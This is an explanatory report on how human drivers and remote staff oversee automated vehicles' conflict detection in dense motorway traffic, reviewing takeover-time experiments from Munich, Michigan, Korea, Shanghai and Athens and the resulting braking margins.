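# Human oversight of automated conflict detection and resolution in dense road traffic

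## Vehicle conflicts, automation levels and the human's role

Automated vehicles scan the road with cameras, radar and often laser scanners, and they brake or steer when their software predicts that they are about to hit another road user. In many of these vehicles, the driver must watch the road the whole time, ready to correct the car. In others, the driver may look away until the car signals that a human needs to take over. When nobody is at the wheel, remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for the most automated vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

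Dense traffic is difficult for all of these arrangements. On a busy motorway, a harmless situation can turn into a collision in under four seconds, so a person can help in time only if they already know a good deal about what is happening.

### Vehicle conflicts

A vehicle conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one changes speed or direction. A car closing on a stationary van is in conflict with it, but a car following another at the same speed is not, however close they are.

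Road-safety researchers studied traffic conflicts long before automated cars existed. Crashes are rare and official records miss many of them, so observers stood at junctions and counted near misses. A 1977 workshop in Oslo proposed defining a conflict as a situation in which road users approach each other so closely in space and time that they risk a collision "if their movements remain unchanged" (quoted in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018). The Swedish technique is stricter and requires a collision course, meaning that a crash will follow unless somebody takes evasive action. Observers grade the conflict by how fast a road user is travelling when they first brake or swerve, and by how many seconds then remain before the collision. A late reaction at high speed therefore counts as a severe conflict even if nobody is hurt.

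The phrase "conflict detection and resolution" comes from air traffic control. In *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods*, Kuchar and Yang compared 33 models, most of them for aircraft, and defined detection as deciding when someone must act and resolution as deciding what to do. A person or a machine can do either. Pilots who fly by sight do both themselves. Under instrument rules, a controller watches the radar and directs aircraft apart, and if that fails, the pilot follows a climb or descent instruction from an onboard system called TCAS. For a car, it makes sense to count braking or steering as part of resolution, since there is no controller who chooses a maneuver for the driver to carry out.

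Kuchar and Yang add that detection and resolution are hard to separate in practice, because the right moment to act depends on the action. On the road, too, a driver who plans to stop behind an obstacle at motorway speed usually has to start earlier than one who plans to steer around it. A car also has fewer ways to resolve a conflict than an aircraft, because it can change only its speed and its position across the road, while an aircraft can also climb or descend.

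### One conflict, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and a van is standing in its lane 233 m ahead. In the classic design, a chain of separate software modules responds to the van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists these modules as sensing, localisation on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control.

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless-taxi operator Waymo says that lidar (a laser scanner) captures precise three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. For the van, this roughly means that lidar measures its distance, the camera images show that it is a van, and radar shows that it is not moving.

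Perception software combines these data into a model of the surroundings. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives maps of free and occupied space as an example. The software also has to track each object, such as a van, by matching it from one set of measurements to the next, because calculating its speed and direction takes a series of positions.

Prediction extends those tracks several seconds into the future. Kuchar and Yang distinguish three ways to do this, all of which apply to roads. A nominal projection assumes that everyone carries on as they are. A probabilistic projection weights a set of possible paths by their likelihood. A worst-case projection assumes the most dangerous move available, such as a neighbour swerving straight into the car's path. Nominal projection is enough for a stationary van, but not for a car in the next lane that may cut in. Kuchar and Yang point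 out that protecting aircraft against very unlikely manoeuvres could severely reduce the capacity of the airspace. Similarly, a car that guarded against the worst move of every neighbour would hardly ever merge.

The software then needs a number that expresses how urgent the conflict is. The usual one is time to collision, the gap to the other road user divided by the closing speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

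For the van this gives 233 ÷ (33.3 − 0), or 7.0 seconds. Detection can be as simple as comparing this time with a threshold. A high threshold makes the car brake for conflicts that would have resolved on their own, and a low one leaves too little room to stop.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes constant speeds. If two cars are travelling at 120 km/h with 45 m between them, their closing speed is zero, so the formula predicts no collision. Suppose the front car then brakes at 6 m/s². One second later it is 6 m/s slower, the gap is 42 m and the time to collision is 7 seconds, the same as for the distant van. But if the front car keeps braking and the rear car does not react, they collide 2.9 seconds after that. Time to collision is a good measure for obstacles that stand still or move steadily, but it overestimates the time left when traffic is braking, so a prediction module that accounts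 for deceleration is worth having.

The car then has to resolve the conflict, either by braking or by changing lanes. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², a car needs about 69 m to stop from 120 km/h, so the car in the example could in theory hold its speed for almost five seconds and still stop short of the van. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the time needed to move one lane sideways changes much less, so steering becomes more attractive at higher speeds if the next lane is free. The planning module computes a path, and the control module turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

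Many newer systems no longer keep these steps apart. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift towards end-to-end networks, which learn from very large amounts of recorded driving to turn raw sensor data directly into steering and acceleration commands. Such a network may have no separate step where a programmer could see that it has detected a conflict. Waymo argues that this makes the network's decisions hard to understand, and says that its own cars therefore carry an independent validation layer, in effect a second conflict detector, that checks every proposed path against physical limits, traffic law and the risk of collision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes the layer as a check on paths that a generative model produces. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, and they do not show how often the check catches a bad path.

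Waymo also uses models that interpret images and language, for instance to read a police officer's hand signals at a crash site, but reports that they are too slow for real-time control. The faster and simpler part of the system therefore has to handle conflicts that are seconds away.

### What traffic density changes

Traffic density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. Ten vehicles per kilometre means one every 100 m, and twenty means one every 50 m. Subtracting the length of a car from 50 m leaves a gap of about 45 m, which a car at 120 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of research on drivers taking over from automation, classifies densities up to 10 vehicles per kilometre as low, 10 to 20 as medium, and 20 or more as high.

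That upper boundary is close to a physical limit. At 120 km/h, motorway flow becomes unstable above roughly 18 vehicles per kilometre of lane, or about 2,160 vehicles per hour in each lane. Above this density, when one driver brakes lightly, each driver behind brakes a little harder than the one ahead, until someone has to stop.

In dense traffic, an automated car has more vehicles to track, and they hide one another. A van visible from 233 m on an empty road may stay hidden behind a lorry until the lorry changes lanes. By then, less than the full seven seconds remain.

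Dense traffic also closes off escape routes. Suppose the next lane carries 20 vehicles per kilometre at 120 km/h, and the automated car avoids a conflict by moving into the middle of a gap there, with about 20 m in front of it and 20 m behind. If it has already braked to 80 km/h, the vehicle behind is closing at 11 m/s and will hit it in less than two seconds unless that driver reacts. Kuchar and Yang distinguish models that treat conflicts one pair at a time from models that examine the whole traffic situation at once. The difference hardly matters on an empty road, but in dense traffic a pairwise method can steer a car out of one collision and into another.

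Stopping is no longer a safe default either. A car that stops in a live lane creates the same hazard as the stationary van in the example, because drivers behind it may not see it until the vehicle in front of them swerves. This matters for the design of any system that responds to uncertainty by slowing to a stop.

Dense traffic is not always highly dangerous, though. In a jam with 50 vehicles per kilometre, one every 20 m, traffic might move at 30 km/h. Each car is then 2.4 seconds behind the one in front, measured nose to nose, and hard braking can stop it in under 5 m. Fast, dense traffic that is close to breaking down into a jam leaves far less margin, which is one reason a jam is a comparatively safe place to let a car drive itself. Density also affects the people who take over from automation, as researchers in Munich measured in a driving simulator.

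### Who must notice and who must resolve

The common scale for automation, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). It is a voluntary standard by an association of engineers. The levels that matter for human oversight in traffic are 2, 3 and 4, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by whether the human or the system is responsible for detecting a conflict and for resolving it.

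| Level | Who must notice the conflict | Who must resolve it | What happens at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, even if the car also detects it | The driver, whenever the car does not brake or steer correctly by itself | The driver takes over at once, possibly without warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car, until the driver has taken over | The car requests a takeover and keeps driving for at least several seconds |
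| 4, driverless operation | The car | The car | The car brings itself to a stop or another safe state |

At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but SAE International credits it with only limited detection of objects and events, so the driver has to do the rest. A Level 2 car may brake for the stationary van a thousand times in a row, but the driver is still responsible for noticing the van each time.

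At Level 3, the car does all the detection, and avoiding crashes is part of its function. Takeover requests are therefore meant for limits that the car can recognise some seconds ahead, and a driver who has been reading cannot be relied on to brake in an emergency. In one of the standard's examples, a system that drives the car in motorway jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and requests a takeover, and the driver steers around the wreckage. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the legal requirements for such systems.

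At Level 4 the car must be able to end the trip safely without human help, within the area and conditions its makers designed it for. The standard allows the car to leave the traffic lanes first or to stop in its path, although in dense traffic the two options affect the vehicles behind very differently.

The standard assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car as a whole. A driver may therefore move between levels on one commute, driving manually to the motorway, using Level 3 in the jam, and driving manually again when the traffic clears. The standard also excludes automatic emergency braking from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment, so a car with excellent emergency braking and no other automated features is still at Level 0.

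These divisions of labour produce three human roles. The first is the supervising driver at Level 2, who watches the road throughout and corrects the car without waiting for a signal. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a growing class of "L2++" systems, Level 2 systems that can do nearly all of the driving on a city trip while the driver monitors and stays ready to take control instantly. The better such a system drives, the less often the driver has to intervene, but the driver must still notice every conflict. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, urges regulators not to underestimate the demands on these drivers.

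At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must stay able to drive. SAE International calls this person a "fallback-ready user". The driver must respond to a request to take over, and often has to rebuild an understanding of the traffic from scratch.

A remote assistant supports a Level 4 car from a distance. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*, the 2021 revision of the standard distinguishes remote assistance, which is giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot handle, from remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates. A remote assistant does not resolve a conflict that is seconds away, because the car continues to steer and brake itself. The assistant influences the car earlier, for example by confirming that it may pass a blocked lane, and a wrong answer can lead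 the car into a conflict that it then has to resolve alone.

SAE International defines these roles by what the system's design requires of a person, regardless of what that person actually does, so a driver who is looking at a phone at Level 2 is still the driver. The definition identifies who should have seen the van, but not whether anyone did. Most of the research on human oversight is about this difference between what people are supposed to do and what they actually do.

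### The vocabulary of a takeover

A takeover request is a signal for the driver to resume control, usually a sound with a message on the display. SAE International's term is "request to intervene", and UN rules use "transition demand". Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both*, distinguish scheduled handovers, such as the approach to a motorway exit, from imminent ones, where the system has encountered something unforeseen. The car can prepare the driver well in advance for a scheduled handover, but conflicts mostly lead to imminent ones.

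Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Liang and colleagues note that researchers commonly detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel. Some studies measure only until the driver's hands touch the wheel, which gives a shorter time for the same takeover.

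The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard or limit that caused the request. The takeover buffer is what remains of the budget after the takeover time, and the driver has to complete the manoeuvre within it. In the van example, suppose the budget is 7 seconds, the car holds its speed until the driver brakes, and another car is perhaps 45 m behind. A driver who first brakes after 3 seconds has 133 m left and must decelerate at 4.2 m/s² to stop in time. One who first brakes after 5 seconds has 66 m left and must decelerate at 8.4 m/s², about as hard as many cars can manage on a dry road.

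A minimal risk manoeuvre is the action a car takes by itself when nobody takes over, usually slowing to a stop. This ability is required at Level 4 but less certain at Level 3. SAE International acknowledges that a Level 3 system might be able to reach an empty hard shoulder but have no such option where there is no shoulder, and a car whose driver never responds may stop in its lane.

Situation awareness means knowing which road users are nearby, what they are doing and what they will do next. Wintersberger and colleagues distinguish a "sufficient" handover, which is complete when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, which is complete only when the driver has regained situation awareness. The measured takeover time can therefore end when the driver has both hands on the wheel but does not yet know whether there is a car in the next lane.

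Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. It can be too high, as when a driver has to assess six surrounding vehicles within two seconds of looking up, or too low, as when a driver watches a car drive well for an hour and has very little to think about.

Overreliance means trusting an automated system beyond what it can do and therefore watching it too little. Trust may also be well founded, as when a driver reads during a Level 3 trip, which the system's designers intended to allow. Reading during a Level 2 trip is overreliance because the driver is still responsible for watching for hazards.

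## Taking over in traffic: the Munich simulator experiments

A driver who takes over on an empty motorway has to find the hazard and avoid it. In busy traffic, the driver must also find the vehicles alongside and judge whether there is room between them. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich measured the effect of traffic by giving the same people the same emergency at three traffic densities. They reported in 2016 that takeovers were later and more dangerous when there was traffic nearby. Results from later experiments in the United States, South Korea and China only partly match theirs, and a pooled analysis from Athens suggests the opposite.

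### One emergency at three densities

The researchers recruited 36 young drivers, aged 23 on average, and 36 older ones, aged 67 on average. Participants sat in a complete, stationary car body with all mirrors usable, facing screens that covered more than 180 degrees of their view. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h and overtook slower vehicles. The researchers told participants that they did not have to monitor the car, but that it would signal them to take over in situations it could not handle.

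Each drive lasted about 20 minutes and contained three takeovers. Each time, a double beep sounded just as a broken-down vehicle appeared in the car's lane 233 m ahead, so nobody could see the obstacle early. The automation switched off at the same moment, and the car began to slow slightly. The distance and the 7-second time budget are the same as in the earlier example of the stationary van.

The neighbouring lanes were either empty or carried 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. These vehicles matched the participant's speed, and at the beep the participant's car was level with the middle of a gap, so a lane change was possible at first at every density. Each participant experienced all three densities, and the researchers varied the order and the lane so that practice would not favour any one density.

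Half the participants also played Twenty Questions throughout the drive, guessing animals by asking the experimenter yes-or-no questions. The game simulated a hands-free phone call.

On the empty road, drivers took 2.57 seconds on average to start steering or braking deliberately. They took 3.42 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre and 3.51 seconds with 20. Drivers therefore responded 0.94 seconds later in the densest traffic than on the empty road, and a car at 120 km/h covers 31 m in that time.

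The researchers also recorded the lowest time to collision that each driver reached, counting a crash as zero. The average fell from 2.77 seconds on the empty road to 1.72 seconds at 10 vehicles per kilometre and 1.59 seconds at 20. Drivers also handled the car more roughly in traffic, with their hardest braking averaging 3.4 m/s² on the empty road and 4.5 m/s² at 10 vehicles per kilometre. Their peak sideways acceleration rose from 2.9 m/s² on the empty road to 4.3 m/s² at 20 vehicles per kilometre. In traffic, slightly more than one takeover in ten ended in a crash with the stopped vehicle or a neighbouring one, significantly more than on the empty road.

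Most of the lost margin seems to come from the late start. While a car holds its speed, its time to collision with a stationary obstacle shrinks by one second every second. Drivers at 20 vehicles per kilometre started 0.94 seconds later than on the empty road and came 1.18 seconds closer to a collision, so the delay alone could account for about four fifths of the difference. This estimate is rough because some of the times to collision in the average were zero because the driver hit a neighbouring car rather than the obstacle.

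The conversation affected takeovers much less than the traffic did. It did not change takeover times, and although drivers who were talking came somewhat closer to a collision, the difference was not significant under the researchers' stricter statistical test. The game did occupy drivers, since those not playing it had a side-to-side gaze range more than 50% wider.

### Why the hands return before the decision

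Traffic density did not measurably affect how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel. According to the researchers, this is because reaching for the wheel is a practised movement that a beep can trigger and a driver can complete without knowing anything about the surroundings. The first real steering or braking input comes after the driver has seen the obstacle, looked for other vehicles and chosen what to do, which takes longer when there is more to look at. A car that checked only for hands on the wheel would therefore miss this delay entirely.

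On average, the drivers in traffic did not regain the margin they lost by looking around. The researchers consider the possibility that a longer takeover time is nonetheless the better reaction, because the driver uses it to look around. This may well be true of an individual driver, since swerving after one second without checking the mirror is a poor reaction.

More surprisingly, doubling the traffic from 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre added only about 0.1 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other measures differed reliably between these two densities either. The researchers suspect a ceiling effect. They cite earlier work on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. In that work, the effect of density levelled off above roughly 15 vehicles per kilometre.

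A likely reason is that the driver's task changes as soon as there is another vehicle nearby. On an empty motorway, a driver can swerve almost without looking. With a vehicle every 100 m, the driver has to check the mirror and estimate a gap, and the same check probably takes about as long with a vehicle every 50 m. The smaller gap may affect the steering that follows. Sideways acceleration was somewhat higher at 20 vehicles per kilometre than at 10, but this difference, too, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers tested no densities between 0 and 10 vehicles per kilometre, so the delay might increase gradually over that range or appear in full with the first car in the next lane.

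### How hard a late driver must brake

A simple calculation shows why a second matters so much. A car at speed *v* with a time budget *T* starts at a distance *vT* from the obstacle. If the driver first brakes at time *t*, the remaining distance is *v*(*T* − *t*). Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, so the driver needs

a = v / (2(T − t))

where *T* − *t* is the takeover buffer. Halving the buffer doubles the braking the driver needs, and as the buffer approaches zero, the required braking grows without limit. The table applies the formula to the Munich takeover times, with *v* = 33.3 m/s and *T* = 7 s. Its last column is for a driver whose takeover time is two standard deviations longer than the average.

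| Vehicles per km | Average takeover time (standard deviation) | Braking needed, average driver | Braking needed, slow driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 s (1.02 s) | 3.8 m/s² | 7.0 m/s² |
| 10 | 3.42 s (1.28 s) | 4.7 m/s² | 16 m/s² |
| 20 | 3.51 s (1.20 s) | 4.8 m/s² | 15 m/s² |

The average driver can stop in time at all three densities, since hard braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s². On the empty road, even the slow driver can barely stop in time. In traffic, the slow driver starts to brake after almost 6 seconds and would need to decelerate at about 15 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow. If takeover times followed a normal distribution, about one driver in forty would be at least this slow. On the empty road, the average driver starts to brake 2.3 seconds before the last moment at which hard braking still works. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, this margin falls to 1.4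 seconds.

The formula doesn't account for the simulated car slowing a little by itself after the beep, or for the moment real brakes need to build up pressure, but these roughly offset each other. More importantly, it leaves out that many drivers will steer around the obstacle instead of stopping, which in theory even a driver who reacts late can still do.

Traffic can block this escape too, and braking makes that happen sooner. Suppose a driver in traffic of 20 vehicles per kilometre starts beside the middle of a gap, about 20 m ahead of the vehicle diagonally behind. The driver brakes at 4.8 m/s² while the neighbouring lane keeps moving at 120 km/h. After three seconds, the car has fallen back 22 m relative to the gap, and the vehicle that was behind is now alongside. The driver can wait for the next gap, but the vehicles there are now travelling over 50 km/h faster than the car. A driver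 in dense traffic therefore has to choose early between braking and steering, and somebody who has just looked up from a book has little time to do so.

### When both neighbouring lanes are full

A related experiment included a situation in which drivers could not change lanes at first. In 2014, Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues tested 48 BMW employees in a simulator whose dome moved to imitate acceleration (*How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*). The speed, the 233 m and the 7 seconds were the same, but the obstacle was a pair of crashed cars with flashing warning lights. In one of four situations, it appeared in the middle lane while vehicles blocked the lanes on both sides, at a density of about 30 vehicles per kilometre. In the other three, the road was otherwise empty.

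Unlike the later density study, the experiment included a group of 16 people who drove by hand the whole time. They heard the same warning tone and did the "two-back" memory task, comparing each item with the one two steps earlier. A second group of 16 did the same task while the car drove itself, and a third group of 16 did a visual search task that drew their eyes away from the road.

In the blocked situation, drivers needed 2.9 seconds to take over from automation with the memory exercise and 2.7 seconds with the visual task, compared with 1.9 to 2.4 seconds on the open road. Average peak braking exceeded 8 m/s² in all three groups, about twice the level in the other situations. The hardest stops reached about 11 m/s², which Radlmayr and colleagues describe as the physical limit for a typical car.

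Fifteen of the 48 participants crashed in the blocked situation, compared with four crashes in the other three situations combined. Of the fifteen, eight had been doing the visual task, three had been doing the memory exercise, and four had been driving by hand. A quarter of the manual drivers therefore crashed, even though they reacted sooner (after 2.3 seconds) and already had their hands on the wheel. The situation was hard even without automation, so its crash rate cannot be attributed to automation alone. With 16 people per group, the difference between three crashes and four is too small to be meaningful, but the visual-task group did significantly worse than the other two.

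### Older drivers

Half of the participants in the Munich density experiment were about 67, so the same data can be used to compare takeovers by age. Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, found no difference in takeover time between the two age groups, and traffic slowed both groups' takeovers equally. The older drivers braked more often and harder, and they kept a longer time to collision. This looks like a cautious style that worked, at least in an emergency where braking was a sensible response. People in their seventies who travel to a laboratory to drive a simulator may also be fitter than average for their age.

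*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, also reports no clear link between age and average takeover time. An experiment in South Korea seems to contradict this, but most of its age effect comes from very few participants.

### Experiments that did not find the delay

In both Munich experiments, more traffic also meant less room to escape. *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020) separated traffic density from room to escape by putting all other traffic in the oncoming lanes. Eighty students at the University of Michigan each took over eight times on simulated city and country roads, with either no oncoming vehicles or 15 per kilometre, and with 4 or 7 seconds' warning. When something blocked their lane, they could always move into a free lane beside it.

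Takeover times stayed between 2.1 and 2.4 seconds regardless of traffic density, and drivers did not brake or steer more sharply in heavy traffic. Du and colleagues conclude that the rougher driving in earlier experiments came from the lack of escape routes rather than the number of vehicles. But heavy oncoming traffic did reduce the safety margin. With 7 seconds' warning, the minimum time to collision fell from about 3.3 seconds to 2.7.

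The Michigan researchers attribute this to longer decision-making, although drivers acted just as soon. Their measure of takeover time may explain how both could be true. They counted a takeover once a pedal moved by 1% of its travel, whereas the Munich researchers required 10% on the brake. A driver who eases off the accelerator while still deciding where to go has therefore taken over only under the Michigan definition.

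The South Korean experiment almost entirely removed the decision by requiring participants to stay in their lane and hold a steady speed. In *Investigating the Impacts of Road Traffic Conditions and Driver’s Characteristics*, So, Park and colleagues (2021) modelled 25 km of the Gyeongbu Expressway and had 49 people take over nine times each, at densities of 4, 12 and 23 cars per kilometre of lane. The average takeover times were 2.30, 2.23 and 2.32 seconds, and these differences are compatible with chance.

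This result would be expected if the delay in Munich came from checking the next lane, because drivers who are not allowed to change lanes have no reason to check. But traffic also slowed from 110 to 75 km/h as density rose, in line with measurements on the real road, and the lower speed may have offset some of the added difficulty.

So and colleagues also timed how long drivers took to steer steadily again after taking over. They write in their abstract that traffic significantly affected this stabilisation time, but their test gave a p-value of 0.090, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The average times, 5.2, 4.3 and 5.1 seconds, also did not rise with traffic density. Bends had a much clearer effect, adding nearly two seconds.

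Older drivers appeared much slower in this experiment, but the difference comes from a handful of women. People aged 60 or over took 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 for those in their twenties. The statistical model behind these figures also gives separate estimates for men and women. Its estimate for men over 60 is 1.9 seconds, slightly faster than for men in their twenties, while its estimate for women over 60 is 5.3 seconds. The whole sample contained only 14 women.

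More recently, Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, compared 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers in a moving simulator, at 10 and 30 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers took over significantly faster in the denser traffic. Experience mainly affected steering, with experienced drivers straying less from their lane and having lower sideways acceleration. Dai and colleagues call the effect of density potentially protective, note that it contradicts earlier work, and suggest that driving cultures may differ between countries.

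Culture may play a part, but the findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The Munich delay appeared between an empty road and 10 vehicles per kilometre and did not change further up to 20. Dai and colleagues did not test an empty road. Takeover times could rise when other vehicles first appear, level off, and then fall somewhat once traffic is so dense that drivers brake instead of trying to change lanes. The blocked-lane results from the BMW simulator also fit this pattern, since drivers there were slower than on an empty road, though by less than a second in most comparisons. Testing this conjecture would require an experiment that exposes the same drivers to densities from 0 to 30 vehicles per kilometre.

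### The contrary result from Athens

The strongest challenge to the Munich result is a systematic review by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, which combined 51 studies of takeovers at Levels 2 and 3. NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, announced the review. It used meta-regression, which treats each study's results as data points and estimates how the outcome varies with the conditions. Takeover time was 10.8% shorter in high traffic volume than in free-flowing traffic, whereas in Munich it was 37% longer at 20 vehicles per kilometre than on the empty road.

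The sign is therefore clearly negative. Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that drivers are more attentive in heavy traffic, and the Michigan experiment offers some support for this. In heavy oncoming traffic, drivers with an easy task looked back at the road sooner than drivers with a hard one, but on an empty road the difficulty made no difference. Du and colleagues infer that drivers with attention to spare had been checking the traffic before the request came.

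Urgency could work in the same direction. In the 129 studies of *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, average takeover time was shorter in more urgent situations, and a hazard may well feel more urgent among many vehicles than on an empty road. However, the Athens results seem to conflict with this explanation, because they associate urgent takeover requests with 36.7% longer times. The two analyses may have classified urgency differently, but because they differ on the direction of such a basic effect, it is hard to rely much on a 10.8% effect of traffic.

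Another possible explanation for the faster takeovers at 30 vehicles per kilometre is that drivers braked instead of changing lanes. A driver who sees at a glance that the next lane is full does not need to search it for a gap and can brake at once. But this would not explain why drivers in the BMW simulator took longer when lanes were blocked and braking was at first the only option. Perhaps they had to look to both sides before they knew that they could only brake.

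The definition of takeover time probably matters at least as much. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023), an experiment from Shanghai, 40 drivers had 3 or 5 seconds to avoid a crashed car, in traffic either below or above 20 vehicles per kilometre. The researchers measured reaction time up to the moment the driver pressed a button to switch off the automation. With a 5-second budget, this took 1.10 seconds in light traffic and 1.03 seconds in dense traffic. Getting around the obstacle and back into the lane then took 6.9 seconds in light traffic and 8.8 in dense traffic. Timing only the button press would therefore make takeovers look marginally quicker in dense traffic, even though the whole manoeuvre took much longer. The researchers also deleted every run that ended in a crash, so both measures leave out the drivers who coped worst.

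Finally, a meta-regression compares studies that differ in many other ways. Suppose one laboratory tests takeovers on a busy city street with 4 seconds' warning, and another on an empty motorway with 10 seconds' warning. The city drivers will probably respond faster, and a pooled analysis may attribute the difference to traffic, even though neither laboratory varied it. Sekadakis and Yannis estimated the effects of other conditions, including time budget and number of lanes, but 51 studies are few for separating so many influences. Martens and Zhang (2020) similarly warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the comparisons between studies in their own meta-analysis of takeover times show correlation rather than causation.

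Traffic volume also differs from density, because it counts the vehicles that pass a point in an hour. Denser traffic can therefore have a lower volume. A jam with 50 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, moving at 30 km/h, carries 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane, whereas traffic with 20 vehicles per kilometre at 120 km/h carries 2,400.

The Munich density experiment is better evidence than the pooled result on whether traffic delays a driver who must choose between braking and changing lanes, because the same people faced the same obstacle and only the traffic changed. Whether traffic lengthens or shortens takeover times in general remains unresolved. A faster takeover is not necessarily safer, because a driver can start braking or steering before seeing the car in the next lane. In the Athens review, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more weaving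 within the lane and moderately more crashes. Du and colleagues found no delay in traffic but still measured a smaller safety margin.

### From the simulator to the road

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that researchers study these emergencies in simulators because they could not safely stage them on a real motorway. But nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and a car body bolted to the floor gives no feeling of braking, so people may brake harder or accept smaller gaps than they would in their own cars. The comparison between traffic densities should be more reliable than the crash rate, since the same unrealistic conditions applied at every density. The Munich researchers call for checks on real roads.

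The simulated traffic was also more orderly than real traffic. The neighbouring vehicles kept equal distances and the same speed as the participant at the moment of the request. On a real motorway, nearby drivers might brake for the obstacle, make room or close the gap. The results describe fast, crowded traffic and do not necessarily apply to a jam.

Practice probably made the participants perform better than ordinary drivers would. They had rehearsed one takeover beforehand and then faced another roughly every six minutes. A commuter who has to take over once in several months will be less prepared, and may be watching a film instead of playing a guessing game. Martens and Zhang add that participants in such studies know they are in an experiment, and that averages don't show the individuals who take much longer and are most likely to crash.

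One participant in the Munich experiments, aged 79, did not notice the beep while the experimenter was answering a question in the guessing game. After five of the seven seconds passed without a response, the experimenter had to intervene. The researchers could not tell whether the participant had a hearing problem or the beep was too quiet, and they left this person out of the analysis of takeover performance. They recommend a series of escalating warnings instead of a single short sound.

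The other difficulty is that future automated cars would probably deal with a blocked lane without asking anybody, much as automatic emergency braking already did, which the researchers acknowledged in 2016. If the car had braked at a moderate 3 m/s² from the moment of the beep, it would have stopped after 185 m, with 48 m to spare, without the driver's help. In dense traffic, stopping like this shifts some of the danger to the vehicles behind, but even slowing down would give the driver more time to find a gap. The experiment therefore measures how people cope when the car does almost nothing for them after the request to take over. Newer cars should leave drivers with fewer such emergencies, but if a car notices an obstacle late, the driver could have much less than seven seconds.

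## How much warning a driver needs: the Delft time-budget proposal

In the Munich simulator, seven seconds' warning was enough for the average driver, but in traffic, drivers who were slow to take over had only about one second left. An earlier warning would help them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology propose that the car set the length of the warning for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. There is good evidence that some drivers need more than seven seconds, but much less that a car can predict which ones. In dense traffic, the car also may not detect the hazard early enough to give anyone extra time.

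### What makes a takeover slow

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The studies' 520 averages, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite these figures in their review as 520 takeover cases, but individual drivers vary more than group averages do. The longest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were probably taking their time rather than struggling.

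Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing one laboratory with another. The table lists some of the average differences. Those marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
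| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

The traffic result supports the Munich findings over the Athens analysis, which associated heavy traffic with faster takeovers. A statistical model of all 520 averages also associates traffic with slower takeovers. Its estimate for a typical urgent takeover rises from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds when the driver has to take other road users into account. This support is only partly independent, because the Munich data seem to be among the 129 studies.

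Drivers who get more warning also take longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues distinguish being able to take over quickly from being motivated to, since a driver in no hurry may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites earlier evidence that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. If so, each extra second still gives drivers at least 0.7 seconds more buffer.

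### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times have a long right tail. Nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but a driver who has dozed off or is looking for somewhere to put a laptop may need ten seconds. These slow responses pull the mean above the median. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mean is about 12% higher, based on 14 studies that reported both.

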